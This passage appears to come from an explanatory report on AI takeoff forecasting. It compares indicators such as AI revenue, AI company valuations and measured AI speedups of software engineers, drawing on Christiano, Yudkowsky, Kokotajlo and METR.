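AI revenue is a better sign than GDP because GDP also counts the rest of the economy. Christiano says the biggest question about takeoff is probably how large AI revenue gets before AI becomes transformative. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars first, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely. Based on Shulman's fraction, a more specific test is whether each doubling of computing power starts to bring in much more than 15% extra revenue, which would suggest that AI is spreading to new kinds of work.

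Revenue can understate AI's progress. Competition can hold prices down while AI becomes far more useful, as Yudkowsky noted. A company or government might also keep its best AI for itself, as in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, and then AI's most important abilities would bring in no revenue.

Investment and the market value of AI companies respond earlier than GDP because they reflect what people expect. Kokotajlo considers the value of leading AI projects a significantly better measure than world GDP. But investors can be wrong. When Christiano predicted soaring valuations, Yudkowsky asked whether they would exceed those of Tesla or Bitcoin, which had both risen enormously with little effect on housing or steel production.

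The speed of AI research is more relevant to this dispute, since both men expect the most dramatic changes to follow when AI improves AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to track how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from the speedup, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and project it forward. If engineers were working 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would be working five times as fast after 18 months.

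They find this more useful than relying only on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long those tasks take a person. Nobody knows what time horizon would let a company replace its software engineers, or whether any finite one would. Speedups are also hard to measure. METR's estimate spans a wide range, and developers in its 2025 trial misjudged their own speed. Companies could make the estimates more reliable by regularly giving some teams less access to AI and comparing how much research the teams complete.
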